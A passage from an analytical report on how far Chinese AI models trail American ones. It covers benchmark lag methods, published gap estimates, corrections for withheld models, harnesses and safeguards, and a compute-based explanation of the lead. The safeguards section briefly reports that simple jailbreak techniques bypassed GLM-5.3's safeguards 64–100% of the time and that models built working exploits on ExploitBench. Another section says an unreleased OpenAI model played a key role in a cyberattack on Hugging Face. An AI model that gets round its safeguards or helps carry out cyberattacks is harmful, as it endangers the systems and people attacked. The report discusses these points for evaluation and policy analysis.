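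Under the stricter rule, which requires an open model's score to exceed the earlier leader's, Epoch finds an average lag of six months. The 5% rule therefore accounts for two of the three missing months. The third probably arises because the frontier advances in steps. Even the stricter rule starts counting only when a better model appears, which gives the short end of the bracket. With a new leader about every seven weeks, a smooth frontier would have passed the open model's level three or four weeks earlier on average.

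The 5% rule suits the question of whether an open model has plausibly caught up, but it is a poor way to estimate the lag. Noisier scores make it harder to show that any earlier leader was better, which makes the estimated lag shorter. Six or seven months is a better estimate for a gap of eight points. An Epoch AI estimate from October 2025, which gives a lag of three months for a gap of about seven points, raises the same problem.

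For its estimate for the United States and China, Epoch AI again goes day by day, but counts two models as equal if their scores are within one point. Even this small allowance can change the result. In Epoch's September table, V4 Pro scores 149.2 and GPT-5 scores 150.0. Without the allowance, V4 Pro's lag at release is 8.5 months, counted from GPT-5. With it, the two models count as equal, so the lag is 6.5 months, counted from GPT-5 Pro (150.3), which came out two months after GPT-5.

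The published average gaps for open-weight and Chinese models differ largely because they were calculated under different rules and over different periods, so they don't show that open-weight models are three months closer to the frontier than Chinese ones. Nearly all the leading Chinese models in that comparison were open-weight, and Epoch says the two gaps closely resemble each other.

Day-by-day averages also differ from brackets, which analysts usually calculate when a new model appears. A follower's lag grows by one day every day until it releases something better, so a measurement on the day of a strong release gives the gap at its smallest. The longest gap in Epoch's series grew to 14 months between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed it. Kimi K3's bracket was 4.4 to 5.3 months on 16 July. Epoch's table of 1 September still had no Chinese model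 above Kimi K3, so the bracket had grown by then to between 5.9 and 6.8 months, close to Epoch's long-run average of seven.

### The published estimates

CAISI's eight-month estimate is based on V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested. But Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scores almost two points higher on the ECI. Its bracket on release was 5.0 to 6.4 months, compared with 8.5 to 10.4 for V4 Pro. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose would have put V4 Pro only about two months behind.

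Two other organisations estimate the gap in percentages. Stanford's AI Index put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026 and called the gap "effectively closed", according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (October 2026). The same article reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the financial news company, most recently put the gap at about 3%, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. According to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, Bloomberg Intelligence had earlier reported a gap of 6% for June and an average of 10% to 15% over the preceding year.

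Most estimates of the gap from the last weeks of 2026 are in months. Tom's Hardware reported on 27 November that Epoch put the gap at six to seven months, comparing Z.ai's GLM 5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5, and that Mozilla put it at three to six. The nine months in the article's headline is a conjecture about what the gap may become. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. ChinaTalk settled on six to seven months in early December.

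| Source | Date or period | Scale | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023–2025 | ECI | Best US and best Chinese model | 7 months on average (range 4–14) |
| Epoch AI | To October 2025 | ECI | Best model and best open-weight model | 3 months, about 7 points |
| Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | ECI | Best closed and best open-weight model | 4 months (6 by the strict rule), 8 points |
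| Stanford's AI Index, in China Daily | March 2026 | Arena ratings | Best US and best Chinese model | 2.7% |
| CAISI | May 2026 | CAISI's own | US frontier and DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in The Next Web | June 2026 | Not stated | Leading US and Chinese models | 6% |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | ECI | US frontier and Kimi K3 | 4.4–5.3 months (trend 6.1) |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Artificial Analysis | US frontier and Kimi K3 | 1.2–1.6 months (trend 2.9) |
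| Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily | October 2026 | Not stated | Leading US and Chinese models | About 3% |
| Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | ECI | Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM 5.3 | 6–7 months |
| 80,000 Hours | December 2026 | "Dozens of AI tests" | Best US and best Chinese models | 6.5 months |
| ChinaTalk | December 2026 | Mainly ECI | US frontier and Chinese models | 6–7 months |

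Most of the estimates fall between four and eight months, but they are not all independent, because seven of the twelve rows are probably based on the ECI. ChinaTalk starts from Epoch's estimate of seven months, and the 80,000 Hours figure seems to be Epoch's too. CAISI is the main independent check, but it tested one Chinese model in a month when another Chinese model scored higher on the ECI. All the estimates use public scores and release dates, so none accounts for models that developers have finished but not released.

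Experts in China tend to estimate shorter gaps. Zhang Yaqin, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that the gap had shrunk from two or three years to two or three months since DeepSeek's breakthrough. The article cites no measurement to support this estimate. Two to three months is close to the gap scaling01 got from the Artificial Analysis index in July, but about half the gap measured with the ECI.

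### How 3% and seven months can both be right

A percentage gap measures how far the follower's score is below the leader's on a given date, while a lag in months measures how much earlier the leader reached the follower's score. For example, V4 Pro's 96% on the SMT 2025 mathematics contest is only 3% lower than GPT-5.5's 99%, but V4 Pro is eight months behind the American frontier on CAISI's whole suite.

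The number of months that a score gap represents depends on how fast the leader's score is rising, which changes over time on a test with a maximum score. Suppose the leader's odds of solving a task triple every seven months, and the follower is always seven months behind. When the leader scores 50%, the follower scores 25%. When the leader reaches 90%, the follower is at 75%, and when the leader reaches 99%, the follower is at 97%. The gap shrinks from 25 percentage points to two, even though the follower is still seven months behind.

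On a scale without a ceiling, the problem is instead that percentage gaps depend on an arbitrary zero. Kimi K3's ECI of 157.3 is also about 3% below Claude Fable 5's 162.5, but moving the index's zero would change that percentage, and the same is true of Stanford's 2.7% on Arena. Moving the zero wouldn't change the gap in months, because the gap in points and the leader's pace would stay the same. At 14 points a year, a gap of about five points equals more than four months.

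Bloomberg Intelligence's percentages are harder to interpret, because neither news report explains what they are percentages of. If they come from tests with a maximum score, some of the fall from 15% to 3% would have happened without any catching up. But a maximum score can't easily explain June's drop of three points in a single month, which Bloomberg Intelligence tied to Z.ai's GLM-5.2, a model that had reached the top of a ranking for agentic coding. On the ECI, the gap between the countries grew slightly that month. Anthropic's release of Fable 5 raised the American frontier from 161.7 to 162.5, while GLM-5.2 scored 152.0 and did not beat Qwen3.7-Max, a Chinese model from May.

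Percentages from different indices are also hard to compare. On 27 November, seven weeks after China Daily reported a gap of 3%, Tom's Hardware reported Artificial Analysis scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is 28% lower. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 in the meantime, so the lead may have grown, but the new model is unlikely to account for all of the difference between 3% and 28%.

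## Correcting for what public scores leave out

A developer's staff often have a better model than public scores show, and customers may get a weaker version than the one an evaluator tested. Internal capability means the best system a developer's staff can use, and released capability means the best system it offers to the public. Deployed capability is what a particular user gets in practice, which also depends on the software around the model, the price, the speed and any restrictions. The right corrections to public scores depend on which of these three capabilities is being compared.

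### Models that developers hold back

Anthropic's staff could use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The company announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. The documented wait for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is shorter. OpenAI had evaluated it internally by 7 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and began releasing it on 3 September.

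Some models never reach customers. Outsiders learned of one OpenAI model only because it played a key role in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had deactivated the model and had not publicly named it by 1 September. Apart from accidents like this, the main evidence that a developer withheld a model is a date in the developer's own documents.

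Withholding makes a published lag too short if the leader waits longer than the follower before releasing a model:

corrected lag = published lag + leader's wait − follower's wait

ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. The two-month figure is the author's personal estimate.

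We can use Mythos as a rough check. Its estimated ECI score is 161, which Epoch's trend line for public models reached in mid-May. If the February version was already that good, Anthropic's staff were about 2.6 months ahead of the public trend. But the February version may have been weaker, which is one reason scaling01 dated Mythos to April. The score is also uncertain by several points, and each point corresponds to nearly a month on the trend line. Two months is therefore plausible for a model that worried its developer as much as Mythos did, but we don't know how long developers held more ordinary models.

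Mythos also did not beat public models at everything. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports Mythos's scores on nine tests, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April, scored higher on four of them. Mythos's clearest leads were on SWE-bench Verified (90% to 81%) and ExploitBench (57% to 41%), which measures how far a model can get in turning known software flaws into working attacks.

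Withholding a model far above the follower's level doesn't change the follower's backward-looking gap. Kimi K3 was far below Mythos, so its lag depends on when OpenAI first had models like GPT-5.3 Codex. Mythos does affect the gap in points and the forward-looking gap.

Followers sometimes delay releases too. The newspaper Mint reported that DeepSeek delayed a model in 2025 because it feared a chip shortage would make the service slow. Any such delay should be subtracted from the correction.

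### Scores that developers report themselves

V4 Pro was about two months behind the frontier on DeepSeek's published results and eight months behind on CAISI's suite. However, DeepSeek's technical paper says V4 trails the frontier by three to six months, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) points out. Correcting to CAISI's figure therefore adds six months to the gap implied by DeepSeek's scores, but only two to five months to the gap stated in its paper.

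Such a difference may arise because a developer chose to report the tests on which its model does well, or because it trained the model on public tests and similar tasks. The usual sign of such training is a high score on a public test and a low score on a private test of the same skill. V4 Pro seems to fit this pattern, scoring 74% on the public SWE-bench Verified and 44% on CAISI's private PortBench.

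But GPT-5.4 mini dropped just as far, from 73% to 41%. Unless OpenAI also trained its small model towards the public test, PortBench is harder and separates models better. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, dropped by a similar amount in CAISI's tests, from 75% to 42%. These results give no reason to think that DeepSeek and Z.ai trained towards the public test more than OpenAI did. The choice of tests is a simpler explanation for much of the disagreement over V4 Pro, because the model did worse on several tests that DeepSeek's report doesn't feature, including ARC-AGI-2 and CAISI's cybersecurity test.

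Selective reporting is easy to spot if you list what a developer left out. Moonshot published 35 results for Kimi K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. scaling01 notes that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, and that none tested cybersecurity or serious mathematics. When Epoch ran its FrontierMath problems, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company network, where it completed 17 of 32 steps on average and the best American models completed 28.5 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

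Adding the missing subjects doesn't always widen the gap. Cybersecurity, one of V4 Pro's worst subjects, was one of GLM-5.2's best. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, but similar in cybersecurity to Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that UK AISI also found GLM-5.2 closest to Opus 4.6 on 70 narrow cybersecurity tests.

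People can also repeat a gap measured in one subject as if it were general. Tom's Hardware described GLM-5.3 as six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5 in intelligence. The underlying result, which Barry published for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, covers only cybersecurity.

American developers also choose which results to publish. The programmer Simon Willison observed that Astra seemed to beat Claude Fable on most benchmarks, but OpenAI reported these results itself. Comparing one developer's chosen results with an independent score for its rival exaggerates the first developer's position, whichever country it is in.

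### The software around the model

A harness is the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and memory while it works. ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the harness can matter. This benchmark puts models into unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and scores them higher for using fewer actions.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It scored 62.7% for about $26,000. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories. Astra scored 99.9% in this harness for about $19,000, and 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

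OpenAI had found the same problem in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship before Astra. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness threw away the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth.

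Astra's 62.7% is the score to use when comparing models, because rivals' models face the same conditions. The 99.9% shows what Astra can do with the features OpenAI sells alongside it, so a comparison of deployed systems should set it against a rival's score in the rival's own best harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that many people had instead compared it with Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness, a mistake TNW had also made in its own coverage. That comparison puts Astra 92 points ahead of Sol, but the lead is 55 points when both use the Standard harness.

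Identical test conditions can still disadvantage some models more than others. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so removing it may lower their scores more than those of models trained differently. This argument is reasonable, although OpenAI has an obvious interest in making it. The Standard harness could therefore understate the lead of a developer whose models depend heavily on that developer's own software.

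Most harness effects are probably smaller than this. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, CAISI used a short prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without it, scores were 5–10% lower. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by about one percentage point on each contest, so the prompt changed the scores by several times the gap between the models. Different scores from two evaluators for the same model are a sign of a harness effect. For example, CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', which it attributes to differences in prompts, agent software and limits on how much text the model may use.

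### Cost, speed and the number of copies

Two models with the same score can cost very different amounts to run. CAISI looked for an American model with similar ability to DeepSeek's V4 Pro at a similar price, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's, counting only tasks that both models solved. This is a change from 2025, when CAISI found DeepSeek's models behind on cost as well as performance.

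The price difference is much larger at the frontier. Astra costs $50 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text), and V4 Pro costs $3.48, about a fourteenth as much. The ratio may differ for the cost per task, because one model may use many more tokens than the other to reach an answer.

Cheap repeated attempts can partly make up for lower ability when answers are easy to check. On tasks that GPT-5.5 solves 80% of the time, CAISI's scale implies that V4 Pro succeeds about 24% of the time. Six independent attempts would give V4 Pro an 81% chance of at least one success. In practice, it would probably need more than six attempts to reach 81%, because a model that fails a task once is likely to fail again in the same way.

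But running six copies takes more chips than running one, and Chinese developers are short of chips. The shortage shows up as slow responses, usage limits and late launches. DeepSeek has admitted that it can't serve V4 Pro to most customers because it lacks chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Moonshot had the same problem a year earlier, and acknowledged complaints that its Kimi K2 model was extremely slow. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware cited a Reuters report that Z.ai had delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips.

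Installed computing power gives a crude comparison between countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72% of the computing power installed worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. If both countries' models needed the same computing power per task, the United States could run about seven copies for every Chinese one. The true ratio could be quite different, because chips vary in how well they run finished models and developers also need them for training.

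When a model's weights are open, its use depends less on its developer's chips. Any company with chips can host V4 Pro. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one hosting company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. DeepSeek's chip shortage therefore limits its own service more than it limits customers abroad. But the Chinese government couldn't count on American hosts in a conflict, and scaling01 argues that in a war the number and speed of a country's own chips would matter.

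So low prices narrow the American lead for a company that needs moderate ability, while the chip shortage widens it for a state that wants to run millions of copies of a model. There is no accepted way to convert either effect into months of lead.

### Safeguards and restricted access

CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards switched off. These safeguards include programs that detect and block dangerous requests, and are separate from the refusals trained into the models. The public versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 have them on. CAISI's scores therefore measure what the models can do without these safeguards, and ordinary customers may get weaker results in the restricted subjects. An evaluator's notes on its setup should show whether the safeguards were on. If they were, some of the failures may be refusals.

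Astra's customers don't all get the same capability either. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI kept its strongest cybersecurity capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. For everyone else, OpenAI trains the model to refuse some requests, runs programs that screen for misuse, and checks for abuse afterward.

Restrictions like these can remove a lead in the models available to ordinary users while the developer keeps its lead internally. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 with open weights in August 2026. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that in Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference small enough to be chance. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3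 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

They work for Anthropic, which sells the restricted alternative, but CAISI had already found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the ExploitBench tasks it was given. For someone without special access, the best available model for this kind of work may well be Chinese, even though Epoch puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Mathematics and ordinary programming rarely trigger safeguards, so this correction should be close to zero there.

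### Correcting the gap for Kimi K3

scaling01 put Kimi K3 between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind the American frontier on the day of its release. Suppose we want to know instead how far Moonshot was behind what American developers had internally.

| Correction | Effect on the gap | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld models | Adds 1 to 2 months | Astra's wait of at least 27 days; ChinaTalk's allowance of two months |
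| Choice of benchmarks | None | Epoch's later score left the bracket unchanged |
| Harness | Unknown, in either direction | One ECI point is worth about 26 days |
| Cost and number of copies | Not measurable in months | Chip shortages affect how widely a developer can run a model |
| Safeguards | None | They restrict customers, not the developer's staff |

The corrected gap is 5.4 to 7.3 months, but uncertainty about Kimi K3's score widens that range to about four to nine months. Epoch's 90% interval for the score implies a published gap of about three to seven months, and the correction adds one to two.

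The benchmark correction has the best support. scaling01's preliminary score for the model used some of Moonshot's own results, and Epoch's later score was higher, so there is no sign that Moonshot's results had inflated the preliminary score.

The allowance for withheld models is still a guess. Calculating it requires the dates when OpenAI's staff first used GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, and assumes that Moonshot released Kimi K3 as soon as it was ready. scaling01's separate suggestion that more thorough American safety testing could add about a month is also a guess. The harness effect is even less certain, because measuring it would mean running Kimi K3 and its American rivals both in a common harness and in their developers' own.

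A company choosing between models it can buy should leave out the allowance for withheld models. The published 4.4 to 5.3 months is then the better estimate of the general gap, though price may matter more to the company than the size of the gap.

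## Explaining a lead by computing power and money

Kimi K3 lags internal American models by five to seven months, which is a small gap considering how much less compute Chinese developers have. Economists would expect compute to matter because it is part of a loop. Revenue and investment pay for compute, which a developer uses to run experiments, train models and serve customers. Better models attract more customers and investors. If this loop explains the American lead, the lead should last as long as the advantage in money and chips.

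American AI developers lead Chinese ones in both revenue and investment. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours, partly because most of them give their best models away. American companies raised $285.9 billion of private AI investment in 2025, more than 20 times the Chinese figure, according to Stanford's AI Index, as reported in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. The true ratio is probably smaller, because the Chinese figure leaves out state-backed funding.

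Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Money also helps developers hire researchers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for purchasing power.

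### Where the compute goes

People often judge a model's cost by its final training run, which produces the released version. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the cost of that run with everything a developer spends on research compute, including experiments, generating training data and training models that are never released. For MiniMax and Z.ai, they used the spending the companies disclosed when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. They estimated the cost of the final runs by dividing the number of operations in each run by the speed that chips achieve in practice, then multiplying the resulting chip-hours by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

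| Developer | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | About $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | About $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | About $27 million |

OpenAI outspent MiniMax by 15 to 1 on final runs, but by 35 to 1 on total research compute. Comparing only final runs therefore understates the spending ratio by more than half. A rival that could afford one run as large as OpenAI's would still lack the money for the experiments OpenAI used to choose that run.

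DeepSeek's claim that it trained a model for $6 million leaves out earlier spending on infrastructure. High-Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, had already spent about $180 million on two data centres, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

These shares measure spending. Final runs probably make up a larger share of computation, because chips sit idle between experiments, after failed jobs and while researchers look for bugs. If experiments used chips half as efficiently as final runs, OpenAI's final runs would account for about 18% of its computation. Z.ai's share also has an upward bias, because its total includes only rented compute and not its own hardware.

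A follower should need fewer experiments, since it can see what worked for the leader. MiniMax's higher share fits this prediction, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's figure also depends on a very uncertain estimate for its video generator, Hailuo. Without Hailuo's training runs, the share drops to about 12%, or somewhat more if we also remove the experiments behind them. Both companies still pay for experiments of their own, even though they are following the leader.

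A compute advantage may also produce an advantage in methods. Epoch AI points out that testing whether a method works at scale takes a lot of compute, and that some methods, such as the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, save a larger share of compute in larger runs. Google developed the Transformer and OpenAI developed the first reasoning models, and both companies have plenty of compute.

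However, a shortage of chips gives developers a reason to look for savings, and trying a risky idea that fails costs less when the training run is small. DeepSeek has found important efficiency improvements this way. But American developers can use DeepSeek's published methods too, so these improvements don't necessarily narrow the gap.

### From a compute ratio to months

We can convert a compute advantage into time if we assume that capability depends only on effective compute. Suppose the leader has *R* times as much effective compute as the follower, and the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of *g* every year. *L* months ago, the leader's effective compute was smaller than it is now by a factor of *g*^(*L*/12). The leader was where the follower is now when that factor equalled *R*:

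*g*^(*L*/12) = *R*

Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for *L* gives

*L* = 12 · ln *R* / ln *g*

Suppose that each year the leader's compute grows fivefold and better methods triple what it gets from each operation. Then *g* is 15. If the leader has 16 times the follower's compute and both use the same methods, the lead is 12 × 2.77 / 2.71, or about 12 months. If *g* were 5 instead, the lead would be 12 × 2.77 / 1.61, or about 21 months.

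Whether *g* is 15 or 5 depends on how quickly the follower learns new methods. It is 15 if the follower has few chips but uses today's best methods. If its methods are instead as old as its models, a follower 21 months behind uses methods from 21 months ago. Both sides then had the same methods when they reached a given level, and the follower is behind only because it took longer to get enough chips. The lag depends on the growth of raw compute alone, so *g* is 5. Under these assumptions, up-to-date methods shorten the follower's lag by more than eight months.

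The lead depends on the logarithm of the compute ratio *R*, so large differences in compute produce much smaller differences in time. Doubling *R* adds about three months to the lead if *g* is 15 and about five if *g* is 5, regardless of the starting ratio. Similarly, a leader that gave up half its compute would lose three to five months. ChinaTalk argues, partly for this reason, that the United States could restrict its developers' compute without losing the lead.

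The formula also implies that if the compute ratio and *g* stay constant, the lead in months stays constant too, even if both sides multiply their compute many times over.

### IFP's estimate of 13 months

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimated that compute alone should put the United States about 13 months ahead. According to ChinaTalk, IFP first estimated that the top American labs have access to roughly 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese labs, including what Chinese labs rent abroad. It then converted that ratio into months using the historical relationship between compute and capability. In the formula above, a 16-fold ratio and a 13-month lead imply that *g* is about 13, close to the 15 in the example.

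IFP also estimated that distillation recovers about half of the 13 months. 80,000 Hours compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. That increase would reduce the ratio from 16 to 4, and the logarithm of 4 is half the logarithm of 16, so IFP's conversion appears to be logarithmic as well.

Subtracting distillation leaves 6.5 months, which is almost exactly the lag that Epoch AI and others measure. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both the growth rate and the effect of distillation are uncertain. If *g* were 5 and distillation were still worth a factor of four, the remaining lag would be about ten months. Adding ChinaTalk's two months for withheld models to the measured lag also makes the agreement worse. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) disputes the premise that distillation is the main driver of Chinese progress.

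### Whose compute to compare

Estimates of the compute ratio range from about 7 to 50, depending on what analysts count. The figure of 7 comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart's estimate of installed computing power.

| What the ratio compares | Ratio | Lead if *g* = 15 | Lead if *g* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power installed in each country since 2022 | About 7 | 9 months | 15 months |
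| Frontier developers and typical "compute-poor" rivals, in Epoch AI | About 10 | 10 months | 17 months |
| Top American labs and Chinese labs, in IFP's estimate | About 16 | 12 months | 21 months |
| AI computing power that each country makes, in 80,000 Hours | About 50 | 17 months | 29 months |

The country ratio counts chips by location, so it leaves out those that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia or Norway. The production ratio would apply if Chinese developers had to rely entirely on chips made in China. IFP's ratio is the most relevant of the four to the current lead because it counts the compute that labs can use.

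Even that ratio isn't ideal, because a capability lead compares the best developer on each side. Several labs in one country may repeat each other's experiments, so their combined compute is less useful than the same amount in a single lab. But even if Chinese companies pooled their chips, they wouldn't be ahead. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that America's tech giants each have more advanced chips than all their Chinese competitors combined.

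Every row in the table gives a longer lag than the seven-month average Epoch AI found for 2023 to 2025. With *g* = 15, a seven-month lag corresponds to a ratio of only about five. Either Chinese developers make up for a factor of about three by learning from American ones, or compute matters less than the formula implies.

### How Chinese developers get chips

A Chinese developer with more money can't simply buy the best chips, because the United States bars Nvidia from selling them to China. In April 2026, Kyle Chan told the House select committee on China that export controls and limited capital both hold back Chinese labs, especially startups.

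The relative importance of money and export controls probably differs between companies. At the prices Denain and Wu assume, MiniMax's $141 million would rent only about 5,000 to 11,000 chips for a year, which suggests that money was a serious limit. ByteDance and Tencent are much richer, yet they go abroad for chips, so the controls probably matter more to them.

The controls have always had gaps. In January 2026 Washington approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, but Beijing told its AI companies to hold off in order to protect Chinese chipmakers. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2026 Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just below the legal limits. One smuggling network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips, slightly more than the cost of MiniMax's research compute for a year.

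Renting is Chinese companies' biggest source of foreign computing power. ByteDance uses a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, and Tencent rents chips from the American company Oracle, but most of the rented compute is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months.

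Chinese chips can't yet replace these sources. Blablová and Rahman's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia, although Chinese hardware is improving. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, has depended on advanced wafers from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains that sanctions increasingly limit Huawei to the TSMC wafers it can smuggle in, and that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC has lower yields and makes worse chips.

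Memory is another bottleneck. The US banned sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips need in December 2024, and only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 use Chinese-made memory. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute at the end of 2027.

Chinese developers still produce competitive models even though the controls greatly reduce Chinese compute. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* argues that export controls affect individual training runs less than the whole ecosystem. A company with fewer chips can still put enough of them into one important run. Final runs take less than a quarter of research compute at the three developers Denain and Wu studied, so a company can protect these runs by cutting experiments or slowing its service to customers.

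The controls also help American developers get more chips. Amazon, one of the largest cloud companies, says it won't have enough compute to meet demand in 2026 or 2027, so mostly American customers buy the chips that don't go to China. A restriction can therefore widen the compute ratio by both reducing Chinese developers' compute and increasing American developers' compute.

### The rental limits of autumn 2026

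Tom's Hardware reports that tighter US Department of Commerce rules on renting chips to Chinese companies have left Asian data centres with spare capacity. Z.ai, which has already delayed its releases, does most of its research on other companies' hardware, so it should be among the first to suffer from a shortage of rented chips.

It is less clear how much of the channel has closed. 80,000 Hours wrote that American rules still let Chinese companies rent top chips abroad, but apparently wrote this before the rules changed. ChinaTalk wrote only that this access "could be getting cut off soon". The spare capacity suggests that some Chinese customers have left, but it doesn't show how many.

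The formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. If Chinese developers lost all their American chips, and those chips provided two-thirds of their compute, *R* would triple. The lead would grow by about five months with *g* = 15, and by about eight with *g* = 5. Losing part of the rental channel should add less.

Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap could reach nine months because of the chip restrictions and new defences against distillation. With *g* = 15, widening the gap from Epoch's estimate of six or seven months to nine would require Chinese developers to lose between a third and a half of their effective compute. A loss that large is possible, but its effect on the gap would take time to appear because models trained before the rules changed are unaffected.

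Some evidence suggests that enforcement can quickly change Chinese access to compute. After the United States threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. But a company that can't import a server may be able to rent it abroad, so access to compute probably fell by much less than 80%.

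### Testing the explanation

The history of the US–China gap roughly fits the formula. Epoch AI guesses that the overall compute ratio hasn't changed much, and thinks this is why the capability gap hasn't either. This is a weak test because Epoch has little data on total compute budgets. Even better data couldn't show that the compute ratio determines the capability gap if both have barely changed.

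The American advantage in disclosed private investment grew from about 12-fold in 2024 to more than 20-fold in 2025, while Stanford described the performance gap as effectively closed. These figures seem to count against money as an explanation for the lead. But Stanford measured the gap as a percentage difference in Arena ratings, which has no clear meaning, and investment takes time to become working data centres, so the gap could still widen.

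Individual models are harder to explain. Epoch notes that the best models don't always use the most training compute, and that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 are probably inefficient for their size. The economic explanation could still hold if total budgets matter more than final training runs and xAI spent less on experiments than its rivals. This is plausible but needs evidence. If xAI also had the larger total budget, compute can't explain why other developers built better models, and the way developers organise their research becomes a more likely cause.

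DeepSeek-R1 presents the opposite problem, because its lag was shorter than the formula predicts. Epoch estimates that training it took about 4 × 10^24 operations, compared with perhaps 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's o1. With *g* = 15, the formula converts this tenfold ratio into a lag of about ten months, but R1 came out only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. A four-month lag corresponds to a ratio of about 2.5, so DeepSeek did as well as the formula would predict for about four times as much compute.

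The comparison is rough because the figure for o1 is a guess that assumes OpenAI built it on GPT-4o with little additional training, and because R1 was close to o1 only on some benchmarks. DeepSeek also knew from OpenAI's release that reasoning models worked, so it didn't have to use compute on less promising ideas. Still, the theory predicts a gap of ten months and the actual gap was four, so it is missing something important.

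Success also brings more compute, because a developer with the best model wins customers and investors and buys more chips with their money. Compute and capability would therefore rise together even if the original success came from better researchers.

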